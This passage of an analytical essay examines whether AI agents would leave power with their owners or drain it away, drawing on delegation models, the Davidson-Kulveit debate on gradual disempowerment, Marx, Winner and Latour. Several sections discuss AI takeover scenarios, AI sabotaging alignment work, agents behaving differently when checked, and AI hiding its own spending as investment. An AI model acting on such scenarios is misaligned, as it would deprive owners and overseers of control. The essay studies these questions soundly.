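The shareholders still received dividends, and many of them did very well. They could also sell to a buyer who would collect enough shares to replace the managers, which gave managers a reason to look after shareholders. So Berle and Means showed that ownership can be separated from control, but not that owners suffer as a result. Some companies don't fit their account. Mark Zuckerberg owns a much smaller part of Meta's shares than of its votes, but he holds most of the votes, so managers there can't ignore him.

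A retailer's shareholders already rely on a chief executive they cannot watch, and an AI agent puts her in a similar position if she cannot keep up with what it does. If Berle and Means are right that shareholders have little control over the large companies they own, the chief executive may have more to lose from the agent than the shareholders do, because she was the one in control.

### A model of who decides

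The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A boss who has the right to overrule her staff but never knows enough to do so has formal authority but little real authority.

In the model, an owner and an agent have to choose one of several projects. (Their agent is an employee, but the arithmetic below works for software too.) The projects look alike until someone studies them, and at least one is so bad that nobody would pick blindly. The owner learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. There are three possibilities:

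1. The owner is informed, and picks the project he likes best. The probability of this is *E*.
2. The owner is not informed but the agent is. The agent proposes its own favourite, and the owner accepts because he has no better idea. The probability is (1 − *E*)*e*.
3. Neither is informed, and nothing happens. The probability is (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*).

The agent therefore has real authority in (1 − *E*)*e* of cases, although the owner could legally say no in every one of them. Let *m* be the match between the two, meaning the probability that the agent's favourite also suits the owner. If a suitable project is worth 1 to the owner and an unsuitable one is worth nothing, he can expect

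*V* = *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *m*.

Suppose the retailer's owner understands 3 per cent of the decisions his company faces and the agent understands 95 per cent. If he decides the cases he understands and leaves the rest to the agent, it decides 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92 per cent, of all cases. He gets about 86 per cent of the possible value if the agent's choices suit him 90 per cent of the time, and about 49 per cent if they suit him only half the time. If he switches the agent off, he gets 3 per cent. Delegating leaves him better off even when the agent is poorly matched to him, but how much value he loses through its choices depends on how often they suit him.

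This result is awkward for the AI-power view. Chin and colleagues hold that control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, an owner with a well-matched agent has gained a great deal of control by giving up nearly every decision.

His position looks worse if he has dismissed staff who helped him understand decisions. Suppose he used to employ an office of buyers, through whom he understood 60 per cent of decisions. The table uses the same formula to show how much of the possible value he gets with and without the buyers.

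| | Agent with 90% match | Agent with 50% match | Agent switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers kept (*E* = 0.60) | 94% | 79% | 60% |
| Buyers gone (*E* = 0.03) | 86% | 49% | 3% |

With a well-matched agent, the buyers add only 8 points, so he will reasonably dismiss them if their wages cost more than that. While he still had them, switching off the agent would have taken him from 94 to 60, but now it would take him from 86 to 3. If the match later falls to 50 per cent, perhaps because the supplier has changed the underlying model, he will still keep the agent, even though he will be worse off than he was with his buyers and no agent. He could try to hire the buyers back, if anyone still does that job.

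The model also explains why the owner might not notice that the match has changed. Understanding one more decision gains him only the difference between his own choice and what the agent would have got him, which is 1 − *em*. That difference is 1 without an agent and 0.145, about a seventh as much, with a well-matched one. Aghion and Tirole let the owner choose how hard to study the projects, and he studies them less when his agent is better. This is sensible, but studying the projects is also how he would find out that the match had changed.

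However, he doesn't need to study many decisions. He understands 30 out of 1,000, and the agent is informed about 28 or 29 of those. If the match is 90 per cent, he will disagree with the agent about 3 times, and if it is 50 per cent, about 14 times. A few dozen checks are therefore enough to tell a good agent from a bad one, though they don't change the other 970 decisions. For this to work, he has to choose the decisions at random, and the agent has to behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking. The retailer's manager looks only at price changes the software flags, which are not a random sample.

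The model assumes that an unsuitable choice loses the owner nothing beyond the missed opportunity, which makes delegation look better than it is when mistakes do damage. The assumption is roughly true of stocking the wrong kettles but not of running an air defence system. If an unsuitable choice instead loses the owner *c* times what a suitable one earns him, an owner who is not informed should accept the agent's choice only if the match is better than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). That threshold is 50 per cent when losses are as large as gains and 90 per cent when they are nine times as large. An agent that is good enough to set prices could therefore be far from good enough to command an army.

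### Why capital might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues borrow the comparison with England's landed aristocracy from Beren Millidge, who uses it as part of an argument that owning capital will not protect people. Even if humanity enters an age of advanced AI owning everything, and there is no war or coup, Millidge expects it to lose most of its share.

Part of Millidge's reasoning is that a new economy changes what counts as capital. Before the industrial revolution, nearly all wealth was land. Landlords knew what a field would yield, so they could set rents that took almost everything a tenant produced beyond his own needs. A factory earned far more per acre than a farm, but only the industrialist knew how much it would earn on a given site. The landlord charged the going rent, and the industrialist kept the rest. In the future Millidge describes, AI systems keep some of the gains for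 the same reason: they understand the new businesses better than human investors do.

Millidge doubts that anyone can use the obvious defence of buying a little of everything. In a period of upheaval, most growth happens in a few new industries and goes to new firms, while an index fund mostly holds companies that are already large. Even now, nobody can invest in every start-up in Silicon Valley. The most successful new firms often need little outside money, so their founders keep most of what the firms make. Many early industrialists began with a small loan for one mine or factory and paid for the next from its profits.

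Small losses to AI systems can also add up. If each round of economic growth creates far more wealth than existed before, and 1 per cent of the original owners' gains in each round goes to AI systems, which reinvest it, the original owners' share of wealth falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If they captured exactly half in each round, their share would fall to an eighth after three rounds.

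His conclusion is close to that of Berle and Means. Investors with money in many companies have little reason to study any one of them, and little ability to follow its internal politics if they did. Usually they can only stop management's worst abuses. AI managers that think faster than their investors and run businesses no human has seen before would be even harder to supervise. People might therefore lose control of their companies long before they lost ownership.

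The argument about leaks requires AI systems that keep property of their own. The aristocrats lost ground to other people, who had bank accounts and families to leave their money to. If the retailer's agent discovers an enormously profitable line in garden furniture, the profit goes to the retailer. Millidge himself sees little economic incentive to build AI systems that pursue their own ends instead of their owners', and expects them to arise from mistakes, from hostile people or from a gradual drift towards more autonomy. His point about supervision needs no such systems, so it is the more serious one for an owner whose agent never takes a penny. (Millidge also expects anyone who starts with a fair amount of capital and looks after it to live far better than people do now, while their share of the whole shrinks towards nothing.)

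### Who would collect the income?

Tom Davidson, who wrote about AI-enabled coups with two others, makes the case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the owners of AI systems, rather than the systems themselves, would disempower people. He calls the piece rough notes from a couple of days' thinking. Several people replied in the comments, including at least two who co-wrote the original paper. Their exchange with Davidson is the best direct argument between the two sides on whether owning AI systems means controlling them.

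Davidson accepts that wages will disappear, but argues that capital will still earn an income for its owners, even if they are a small fraction of humanity. They don't need to be clever investors, because they can have a superhuman AI invest for them. He also sees no reason why competition should lead AI systems to own anything. A person could keep up with his most reckless rivals by telling his AI systems to make him as much money as possible and never checking on them.

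If AI systems earned wages, he expects competition would push those wages down to what the systems cost to run, since anyone can build more computers and run more AI workers on them. A system that spends everything it earns on renting its hardware cannot save. If it did have money left over, a government could tax its income at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people.

A commenter objected that by the same reasoning no company could ever grow, since competition ought to push its revenue down to its costs. But some companies earn a little more than they spend, invest the difference, and build a lasting advantage. The commenter also thought that a machine's income would be about as hard to tax as a corporation's, because an AI system could pass off its own consumption as investment. Davidson found this possibility interesting. A data centre that an AI system builds for its own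 purposes looks much the same in the accounts as one it builds for the shareholders, and only someone who understood the business could tell them apart.

Another commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advisers were. Davidson replied that such rules would keep out AI systems too, which leaves the gains with the people who are allowed to invest. His reply is a good one and makes the owner-power view more likely, though keeping AI systems out doesn't help people who own no shares in these companies.

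### Property needs a state

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that shares and tax revenue are worth having only while a state enforces the claim to them. People in Britain and America think of property rights as very stable because their states have been stable. People who live on dividends and benefits depend more on the state continuing to take their side.

This puzzled Davidson, since property already depends entirely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker can recover from the theft of her savings by going back to work, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and one bad decision by a government could ruin people for good.

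This argument is strong for ordinary shareholders but weaker for people who run the state or are rich enough to influence it, and Davidson's case always depended on that second group.

### What happened to the kings

Kulveit asked in return why anyone would expect formal power to go on producing real power. In Britain, much is done in the King's name, but he decides very little of it. Kulveit's best example is the tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the 13th century, when the king had considerable say over what they charged and could spend the money himself. The revenue is still the King's in name, but he no longer has much to do with it.

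David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author, made the same comparison when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. He said that kings became figureheads who receive "only a very small surplus", even though they had once held absolute power, and suggested that the same could happen to the owners of AI.

One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answered that British kings lost their power to Parliament only after a great deal of bloodshed. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted much narrower powers. Britain lost its American colonies in a violent revolution over taxes, and then the French beheaded Louis XVI. After that, Parliament could ask British kings for their remaining power without force, and the kings saw that it was wise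 to give it up. The equivalent for AI would be for AI systems to seize several countries by force and for the rest to surrender. But Kulveit and colleagues say their argument doesn't require a sudden takeover like this.

The rejoinder is right about the history, and it exposes a gap in the comparison with Charles I. He lost to a Parliament that wanted his power and had raised an army to take it. In the gradual account, no AI system needs to want power, so it isn't clear what corresponds to Parliament. The comparison shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that went with it, but not that a ruler can lose power when nobody is trying to take it.

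The same commenter offered a more peaceful explanation that suits Kulveit's side better. Most of the best writers were commoners, and many argued that commoners should have more power. Aristocrats read them anyway because they were good, and some were persuaded. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, though it would presumably have preferred an equally funny writer who flattered it. AI systems that produced most of what people read and watched could persuade owners in a similar way. But the commenter doubted this, because wit would no longer be scarce. Even if people who wanted humans to stay in charge paid for only 1 per cent of the output, that might include something as entertaining as the rest, and owners could choose it.

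Kulveit thinks money protects people from influence less than this suggests. He believes Elon Musk's opinions have been shaped in part by anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. Davidson replied that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that the ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence. If that is true of owners in general, those who adopt such ideas will lose influence to those who don't, and owners as a group will keep control. One example can't settle this, and neither Davidson nor Kulveit offered better evidence.

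Under a forum post announcing the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett, whose wage forecasts came up earlier, asked whether a peaceful decline in human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence as economies grew, which most people do not regard as bad. Perhaps it might be good, but the owners would still have lost control, and Barnett assumes that they could.

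### A few dozen people

Davidson's strongest argument is that few people would need to agree. A handful of countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If competition were leading those people to ruin, truthful AI advisers would tell them so, and they would have every reason to agree to slow down. He expects them to reach agreement easily because they would face the same choice repeatedly.

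Game theory gives some support to the idea that rival leaders can keep an agreement not to race. Suppose two leaders each gain 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both race, and that a leader who races alone gains 5 points that year while the other gets nothing. In a single year, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Over many years, a leader who breaks the agreement gains 2 extra points once and then loses 2 points in every later year, because both then race. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as breaking it for any leader who values each year at least half as much as the year before.

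But a year of racing might win a permanent lead, leaving no later chance to punish it. Each leader also has to know whether the other is cheating. Davidson, arguing against his own position, describes how this check could fail. One country's AI can't trust a promise from another country's AI without inspecting the data and code that produced it. The other country won't allow the inspection, because it has no more reason to trust the AI that would carry it out. He also grants that the group could include hundreds of people, many of whom hate one another. They might have persuaded themselves that nothing of value was at stake.

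A co-author of the paper could imagine the leaders losing power quite easily. A leader might accept a bargain that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI would take over his domain and do as it pleased. In terms of the example above, he values next year at less than half of this one, or at least cares little about the year 2130. Once some people accept such bargains, others have to follow, because a ruler who falls too far behind in the present won't have a future to protect. The co-author added that even leaders who wanted to cooperate might never agree on how to divide the gains.

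Davidson replied that this story seems to involve disobedient AI, because a leader whose AI represented his interests could hand his domain to it and lose nothing. The co-author answered that hard choices between the present and the future would be enough, even without disobedience. But the co-author's "true objection" was that AI that reliably serves its owner may perform much worse than AI that doesn't, so people may know how to build the safe kind and still be unable to accept the loss in performance.

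That objection is easier to defend than the comparison with kings. It also makes the AI-power view depend on how much performance an owner gives up for obedience, which nobody in the exchange estimated. A few dozen frightened leaders could probably agree to accept a loss of a couple of per cent, but probably not a safe system that takes a week over a battle plan the other kind finishes in a minute.

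Another commenter asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Davidson thought this was a fair point. He suspects that AI advisers would warn leaders of their own deaths but might not do enough to warn them of a slow decline in what humanity could have achieved. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses power even though AI does as it is told is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He gives no calculation, and he found the opposing case more convincing than he had expected when he tried to write it down.

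### Aligned with whom?

Much of this exchange depends on what "aligned" means. Suppose the retailer's shareholders vote to close the company. An agent aligned with its owners would sell the stock and pay them. One aligned with the company as an institution would look for a way to keep it going. One aligned with people's considered interests would ask whether the shareholders would come to regret the decision, and perhaps what would happen to the packers.

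If AI obeys its owners, they can lose control only through their own choices, such as competing too hard, asking for the wrong things or not paying attention. Davidson's argument is strongest here, because an owner who discovers the mistake can give a new order. But the owner would still need people who understand the business well enough to know what to order, and, as the table of the buyers suggests, he may have dismissed them.

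Kulveit doubts that large institutions would use AI of this kind. He doesn't think a few dozen people control states and companies, and he sees the person nominally in charge as often more of a servant. If government AI systems were aligned with the American state in general, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. Aligning the systems with the president personally would turn the republic into a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight.

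Davidson asked why the officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would neglect the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's side answered neither question in the thread. The officials may be unable to change the AI's goals because people deliberately prevented them from doing so. An AI system that obeys the law and ignores an illegal order from the president is the best protection anyone has proposed against a coup that needs no soldiers, but it is also a system the president does not control. Whether anyone else controls it depends on who can change the law and whether they understand what they are changing.

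Owners would not control an AI that served people's considered interests either, because it would sometimes refuse them for their own good or for other people's. Davidson is comfortable with that. He considers humans selfish and often incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI that would use it better. Kulveit agrees that the convincing versions of his scenario require misaligned AI if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want on reflection. But he maintains that they do not require AI to be misaligned in the more usual sense, in which an aligned system does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well.

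Davidson and Kulveit still disagreed after clearing this up. Davidson said that if AI met Kulveit's more modest standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He also doubts that AI could stay half-aligned for long, because owners would set millions of AIs to work on the problem. Those AIs would either be trustworthy enough to fix it or make little progress. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which is the older fear of an AI takeover, or they might have no wish to help but not hinder people either. Davidson thinks people would probably notice if the AIs weren't trying to help, though he allows that the problem could persist. Even successful research could make AI better at following orders without settling whose orders it should follow or whether those orders were good.

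The same difficulty affects the match between owner and agent in Aghion and Tirole's model. An agent told to raise this quarter's profit might do what its owner asked 90 per cent of the time, but what he would have wanted on reflection only half the time. The owner is then getting 86 per cent of what he could have, judged by his instructions, but 49 per cent judged by his considered interests. If he checks the agent's work only against his instructions, he will conclude that he is getting 86 per cent.

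## Can a machine, a company or a market hold power of its own?

The gradual account can be true even if no AI system wants power, and many political-economy critics say that software can't want anything. If they are right, and only a being with wants can hold power, then any power the retailer's packers and buyers lose must go to other people, and the AI-power view looks confused. The dispute therefore depends partly on what something must be like to hold power.

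### Minds, aims and traffic jams

Suppose the retailer's agent stops giving a packer Sunday shifts, and she asks who did this to her. Whether "the agent" is a good answer depends on which standard of agency one applies.

1. Conscious intention: the agent has power over the packer only if it is aware of her and means to cut her shifts, as a spiteful foreman might.

2. Predictable aims: the agent has power over her if people predict its behaviour best by assuming that it pursues a goal. It need not be aware of anything.

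3. Unaimed constraint: something has power over her if it limits what she can do, even though nobody and nothing aims at that. Ten retailers' agents might copy one another's delivery times until no warehouse in town needs packers on a Sunday. None of the agents was trying to bring that about.

The standard of predictable aims comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work it out from physics, or assume that the thing will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock. Or one can ascribe beliefs and goals to it and ask what a sensible agent would do if it had them, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. Hardly anyone can follow a chess computer's calculations, but a player who assumes it is trying to win will rightly expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett thinks that having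 beliefs and goals amounts to being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers disagree, but they can still find the test useful.

Things can pass the test to different degrees. Attributing goals to a thermostat adds nothing to a description of its switch. Luna, the agent that runs the shop in San Francisco, passes in part. Someone who assumed it was seeking profit could have predicted many of its stock orders, but not the 999 toilet-bowl covers it put out for sale.

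The AI-power view does not depend on conscious intention. An agent would need predictable aims to keep a company growing against its shareholders' wishes, or to deceive them to avoid being switched off. The argument about competition requires only a constraint that no one aimed to create, because each owner can give up oversight to keep pace with the others without any machine having planned it. Showing that AI has no mind therefore refutes stories about resentful machines but very little else. A critic might reply that a traffic jam is in drivers' way but has no power over them. One can reserve the word "power" for beings with minds, but that does not help owners who can't change their company's course.

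Whether something has aims or only constrains people matters to anyone trying to get control back. A chess computer whose attack is blocked finds another one, and an AI system with aims might get around a new law in the same way. A traffic jam has no aims, and it clears when fewer people drive. Competition is in between, because a market has no aims but the firms in it do, and some of them will find loopholes in a new law.

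The owner-power view requires more agency than this, because it holds only if there are people at the top who could have changed the outcome by deciding differently. The critics' most famous predecessor was not sure that such people existed.

### Capital without a master

A farmer who sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money has what he wanted and can stop. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 has only gained more money, and he has as much reason to trade with the £110 as he had with the £100. Marx concluded that this second process has no natural end. He described the merchant as its representative, "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". In German he called the value that grows in this way an "automatic subject", which the first English translation rendered more vaguely as an "automatically active character".

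Competition forces a mill owner to expand his business in order to keep it. If he spent all his profits on himself, he would soon be running old machines against rivals with new ones. Marx wrote that each capitalist feels the laws of the system as "external coercive laws" and is only one wheel in the mechanism. The same book also describes mill owners using machinery to break strikes. The two claims are compatible because an owner can have a great deal of power over his workers and almost none over the terms on which he competes.

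Marx did leave the owner some choice, calling the division of profit between new machinery and his own pleasures "his deliberate act". He quotes a Dr Aikin, who reported in 1795 that a Manchester manufacturer of the early eighteenth century risked his neighbours' remarks if he served his guests a pint of foreign wine. Later manufacturers lived much better, but Marx thought some of this luxury had become a business necessity, because displaying wealth made it easier to borrow.

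The philosopher Søren Mau (2021) sets out to build a theory of this impersonal power in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, whose title is Marx's phrase for it. He argues that economic power is distinct from both violence and ideology. According to *On the Economic Power of Capital* (2023), Spectre's interview with him, it works by shaping people's surroundings so that they have to act in a certain way. The packer has no land and few savings, so she applies for jobs like the one at the warehouse without anyone having to threaten her or convince her that the work is good.

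Mau's book *Mute Compulsion* argues that owners are subject to this power too, a view summed up in the title of *Capitalism Makes Everyone Bend to Its Will, Rich and Poor Alike* (2023). In *The Despotism of Subsumption* (2023), an extract from the book, he calls the capitalist's authority at work "merely the form of appearance of the impersonal power of capital". The retailer's chief executive, for instance, can give the packers orders, but if those orders lost money for long enough, she would be replaced or the company would fail, and someone else would give profitable ones.

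Marxists disagree about how literally to take the description of capital as an "automatic subject". A 2026 review, also called *Mute Compulsion*, explains that Mau treats capital as a social logic that competition carries out, not as an actor, so the constraint it imposes is unaimed. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, takes the word "subject" more literally and argues that capital tries to rule out competing human subjects in the workplace. The AI-power view does not need this stronger reading.

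If Mau's theory is right, owners may rule their employees without anyone ruling the system. This doesn't mean that owners and workers are equally bound, since a shareholder who is tired of competition can sell everything and live on the money, while a packer still has rent to pay. A political-economy critic who accepts the theory has already accepted that power can exist without anyone controlling it, and can hardly object when someone else says that AI might have such power.

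Marx's phrase also suggests how AI could change the owner's position. In his account, capital gets its consciousness and will from a person, who may one day prefer to spend the profit on wine rather than new machinery. An AI agent told to maximise profit could make the same investment decisions and would have no desire to spend the profit on itself.

### "What governs?"

Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) framed the problem around machines rather than money. According to *Reframing Technocracy*, Winner invited readers to ask "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?". He wanted to know whether an advanced technological society has requirements that prevail whatever the character of the people who seem to be in charge.

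One way this could happen is through what he called technological drift, in which people gradually commit to a technology without seeing how hard it will be to leave. The Society Pages describes his idea that each machine requires other machines and services, which have their own requirements. The retailer's agent might begin by scheduling packers. The warehouse then rearranges its shelves to suit the schedules, suppliers install software that answers the agent's messages, and the payroll office stops accepting timesheets from any other source. Each step is sensible, but by the end the retailer can't switch off the agent without replacing all these arrangements too, even though nobody decided to make it so hard to remove.

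Winner also described "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio summarises as people adjusting their ends to fit the means they have. Suppose the retailer's founders wanted to sell good kettles. The agent can count clicks and returns but can't measure how pleasant a kettle is to use, so the managers come to define a good kettle as one with many clicks and few returns. They now achieve their goal nearly every time. If control means setting goals and reliably achieving them, the managers seem to have plenty of control, but they chose this goal because the agent could reach it.

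Three years later Winner published his essay on bridges and tomato harvesters, which describes designs that serve some people at the expense of others. The two views are consistent, since a machine may serve its buyers at first and later limit their choices. Noble's comparison of two factories is a reason not to rely too heavily on the question "What governs?" General Electric and the Kongsberg plant in Norway had the same kinds of machine, but only the Kongsberg operators could routinely edit the programs, so it mattered a good deal who governed.

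### A court that overrules its judges

Unlike markets, companies and governments have procedures for reaching decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such a procedure can make a group an agent in its own right. Their argument relies on a standard for agency much like Dennett's and on a paradox about voting.

Pettit's earlier *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives an example with three judges. They must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

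| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority finds that the evidence was fine, a majority finds that the confession was voluntary, and a majority favors a retrial, which would require a problem with one or the other. A court that has to give reasons can't announce that combination of findings. It can have the judges vote only on the evidence and the confession and accept the result, but then the defendant gets no retrial, although two of the three judges think he should have one.

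Asking each judge about a retrial would give the wrong prediction of the court's decision. Treating the court as a single body that reasons from its own findings works better. List and Pettit argue that a group that keeps its judgements consistent in this way has attitudes that can't be worked out question by question from those of its members. Similarly, a company board's past votes on separate questions could commit it to a policy that most directors dislike.

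Other philosophers reply that the judges can see this too. If Judge A cares mainly about the retrial and knows how the court will count, he can pretend to believe that the confession was forced. The vote on the confession becomes two to one in favour, and the defendant gets his retrial. Explaining that result requires looking at Judge A's motives and his grasp of the rules, rather than treating the court as an agent. This supports the owner-power view, since an organisation that seems to have a mind of its own may be controlled by whoever understands its procedures best. But it doesn't show that someone is always in control, and when the judges vote honestly, none of them controls the outcome.

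### Systems that run on people

In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman compares AI with states and corporations. The summary from his publisher, Profile Books, describes these as robots that people began to build a few hundred years ago and that, unlike people, need never die. Publishers Weekly adds that they pursue purposes that outlast any human and make decisions that would baffle an individual. If Runciman is right, people have already handed over much power to artificial agents, and on the whole have become richer and safer since. But he also calls states and companies "both like and unlike AIs", according to Kirkus Reviews.

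The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi include markets in the comparison in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023). They begin with a popular cartoon that depicts language models as shoggoths, the artificial servants who rebel against their creators in a horror novel by H.P. Lovecraft. They argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of this sort. All of them make a complicated world manageable by discarding most of the detail. A firm that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how lithium is mined, because the price contains the information that matters to it. An official's form condenses a family's circumstances in the same way, and a language model condenses an enormous quantity of text. Danzig groups the three together for much the same reason in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*.

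Farrell (2023) writes in *Shoggoths amongst us* that none of these systems is intelligent or makes choices, but that all have tendencies that are hard to trace to what particular people want. Shalizi had written in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that markets and bureaucracies have an "implacable drive" to expand. He apologised even for the word "drive", and thought "agenda" and "purpose" would make them sound too human. By the standards above, he is describing markets and bureaucracies that constrain people without having aims.

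Even an absolute ruler can depend on such a system. Farrell and Shalizi's later paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology*, describes how provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests. The central government had full formal authority, but it relied on those figures when it took crops, and more than 30 million people starved.

Farrell concludes from the comparison that people can stop worrying about the Singularity, the moment when AI is supposed to outstrip humanity, because something like it already happened during the industrial revolution and machine learning won't overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets have. But "or any less" weakens the reassurance. If markets and bureaucracies have had so much power over people without having minds, AI's lack of a mind is no reason to expect it to have less.

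The comparison also fails in an important respect, because the market, the corporation and the state "actually run on human beings", as Shalizi remarked in *On Shoggothim* (2023). A company has always needed people to pack its boxes and sign its contracts. The court in Pettit's example can overrule its judges, but it still needs them in order to sit. Implicit alignment depends on this need for people, which sufficiently capable AI could remove, though Luna's shop still has human staff for now. Humanity's centuries of living with companies are therefore weak evidence that it could live with companies that have nobody in them.

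Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's plan for AI, has made forecasts that fit both sides of this dispute. Farrell and Shalizi quote him as saying that a chief executive's order loses accuracy as it passes down the ranks, while a million AI agents would carry it out at once. That would strengthen the person giving the order. He has also reportedly predicted "AI as governments", which would leave it unclear whether anyone was giving orders.

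Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can replace officials so neatly, because officials do much more than carry out orders. They cite an example from the political scientist Herbert Simon and his co-authors. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Officials at every level had to make such choices, and no calculation can find the best balance because the two goals have no common unit. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that the problem is political and that AI won't solve it.

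That seems right, but the officials had no formula either, and they chose anyway. An AI system could replace them without finding the correct balance, as long as its superiors put up with its choices. If every level of an organisation makes political choices, replacing the people at every level with software hands those choices to the software, whether or not it makes them well.

### An excuse for the people who profit

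The idea that power can operate without anyone controlling it is convenient for people who want to avoid blame. A manager can tell a packer that the system cut her shifts, and a chief executive can tell a reporter that the market left her no alternative. Gebru and her co-authors were worried about this when they insisted that people and corporations, not digital minds, cause the harm.

Farrell and Shalizi give an example that supports the objection. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Honest traders on both sides gained from this. But the owners of the grain elevators, where the grain was stored, learned to mix just enough good grain with poor grain to get the whole lot into a more expensive grade. Farmers felt cheated and found it hard to organise against a scheme that looked like a technical matter.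 Finding out who owned the elevators would have helped them more than being told, truthfully, that the grading system was an impersonal structure for processing information.

Runciman's readers have disagreed in the same way. A Merion West reviewer read *The Handover* as a plea for democratic states to discipline the people who now control the technology. The New Statesman's reviewer (2023) thought its detached tone came closer to political quietism. The best-known argument for excusing individuals is in the preface to *Capital*, where Marx wrote that his approach could "less than any other" make the individual responsible for relations that had formed him.

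The reply is that people can be responsible for harm they no longer control, as the owner of the leaking chemical plant is. A drunk driver is not in control of his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he was in control when he picked up the keys. An owner who dismisses everyone able to check an agent is in a similar position, and could truthfully say that the agent did it and still be responsible.

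An owner who would have gone bankrupt if she alone had kept her staff is harder to blame than the driver, who could have taken a taxi. But a government can tax the profits, or ban the practice for her and all her rivals at once, without finding her guilty of anything. So even if competition did force her to let her staff go, she need not be allowed to keep the money.

Critics can make the opposite mistake of assuming that the person responsible for a problem is able to fix it. A court could fine the retailer's chief executive for every unlawful schedule the agent produced, but she might have no staff left who know how to write a lawful one.

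## What if power lies in the arrangement of people and machines?

A chief executive who cannot get a lawful schedule written still runs the company, employs the packers and rents the agent, but she has lost the working connection between them. Science and technology studies (STS) starts from such connections. Actor-network theory, which attributes actions to people and things together, owes much to the French sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, whose best-known cases concern doors, hotel keys and shellfish.

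### A door that nobody would close

Latour (1992), in *Where are the missing masses?*, asks how a history of science centre in Paris could keep its door shut in winter. Teaching visitors to close it would mean training hundreds of people. A porter is only one person to supervise, but he costs money and may fall asleep. A strong spring is cheap but slams the door, so regulars learn to keep their distance and newcomers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer stores some of the force of each visitor's push and uses it to shut the door gently.

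Latour calls handing a task to a thing "delegation", and he gauges how much the thing does by imagining it gone and listing the work people would have to do instead. He calls the behaviour that the thing then imposes on people "prescription". For example, a door with a hydraulic closer needs a firm push, so his small nephews and his grandmother could not get in unaided. It also gets in the way of anyone carrying packages, which usually means workers. Latour borrows here from Winner's essay on the politics of artefacts, but his example does not depend on a designer like Robert Moses who means to exclude people, since the door would keep grandmothers out even if nobody had thought about them.

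One freezing February day the door-closer failed, and somebody put up a note saying it was on strike and begging people to shut the door themselves. Latour walked past and found the door open.

A rule can pass into a thing in the same way. In *Technology is Society Made Durable* (1991), an essay in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), Latour describes a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their keys at the desk when they go out. The manager asks them to, then puts up a sign, then adds "please", and finally fastens a heavy metal weight to each key. Most guests now hand their keys in, but obedience has little to do with it. They want to get rid of an awkward lump in their pocket. Latour calls the manager's plan a programme and anything that works against it an anti-programme. If a guest breaks the ring that holds the weight, the manager has the next one soldered. (Jedlička,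 who draws on STS, complained that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out countermoves of this kind.)

In a second version of Latour's story, the manager stops asking guests to return their keys, stops putting up signs and relies on the weights alone. Guests then carry key and weight wherever they go, because they don't know what he wants. Latour concludes that power belongs to the whole chain rather than to any single link. But the story is invented, and a really enormous weight would presumably work without a sign, so the story illustrates his claim without proving it.

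### The gun and the person holding it

In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour refuses to choose between blaming the gun and blaming its user, as the American argument over gun control seems to demand. A FutureLearn course page explains why he finds the choice absurd. Supporters of gun control believe that having a gun changes the person who has it, not that guns go off by themselves. Their opponents accept that the gun plays a part, but think a killer could have used something else. According to *A Feel for Things*, an essay on firearms and rhetoric, Latour attributes the killing to an agency that emerges when the person and the gun come together.

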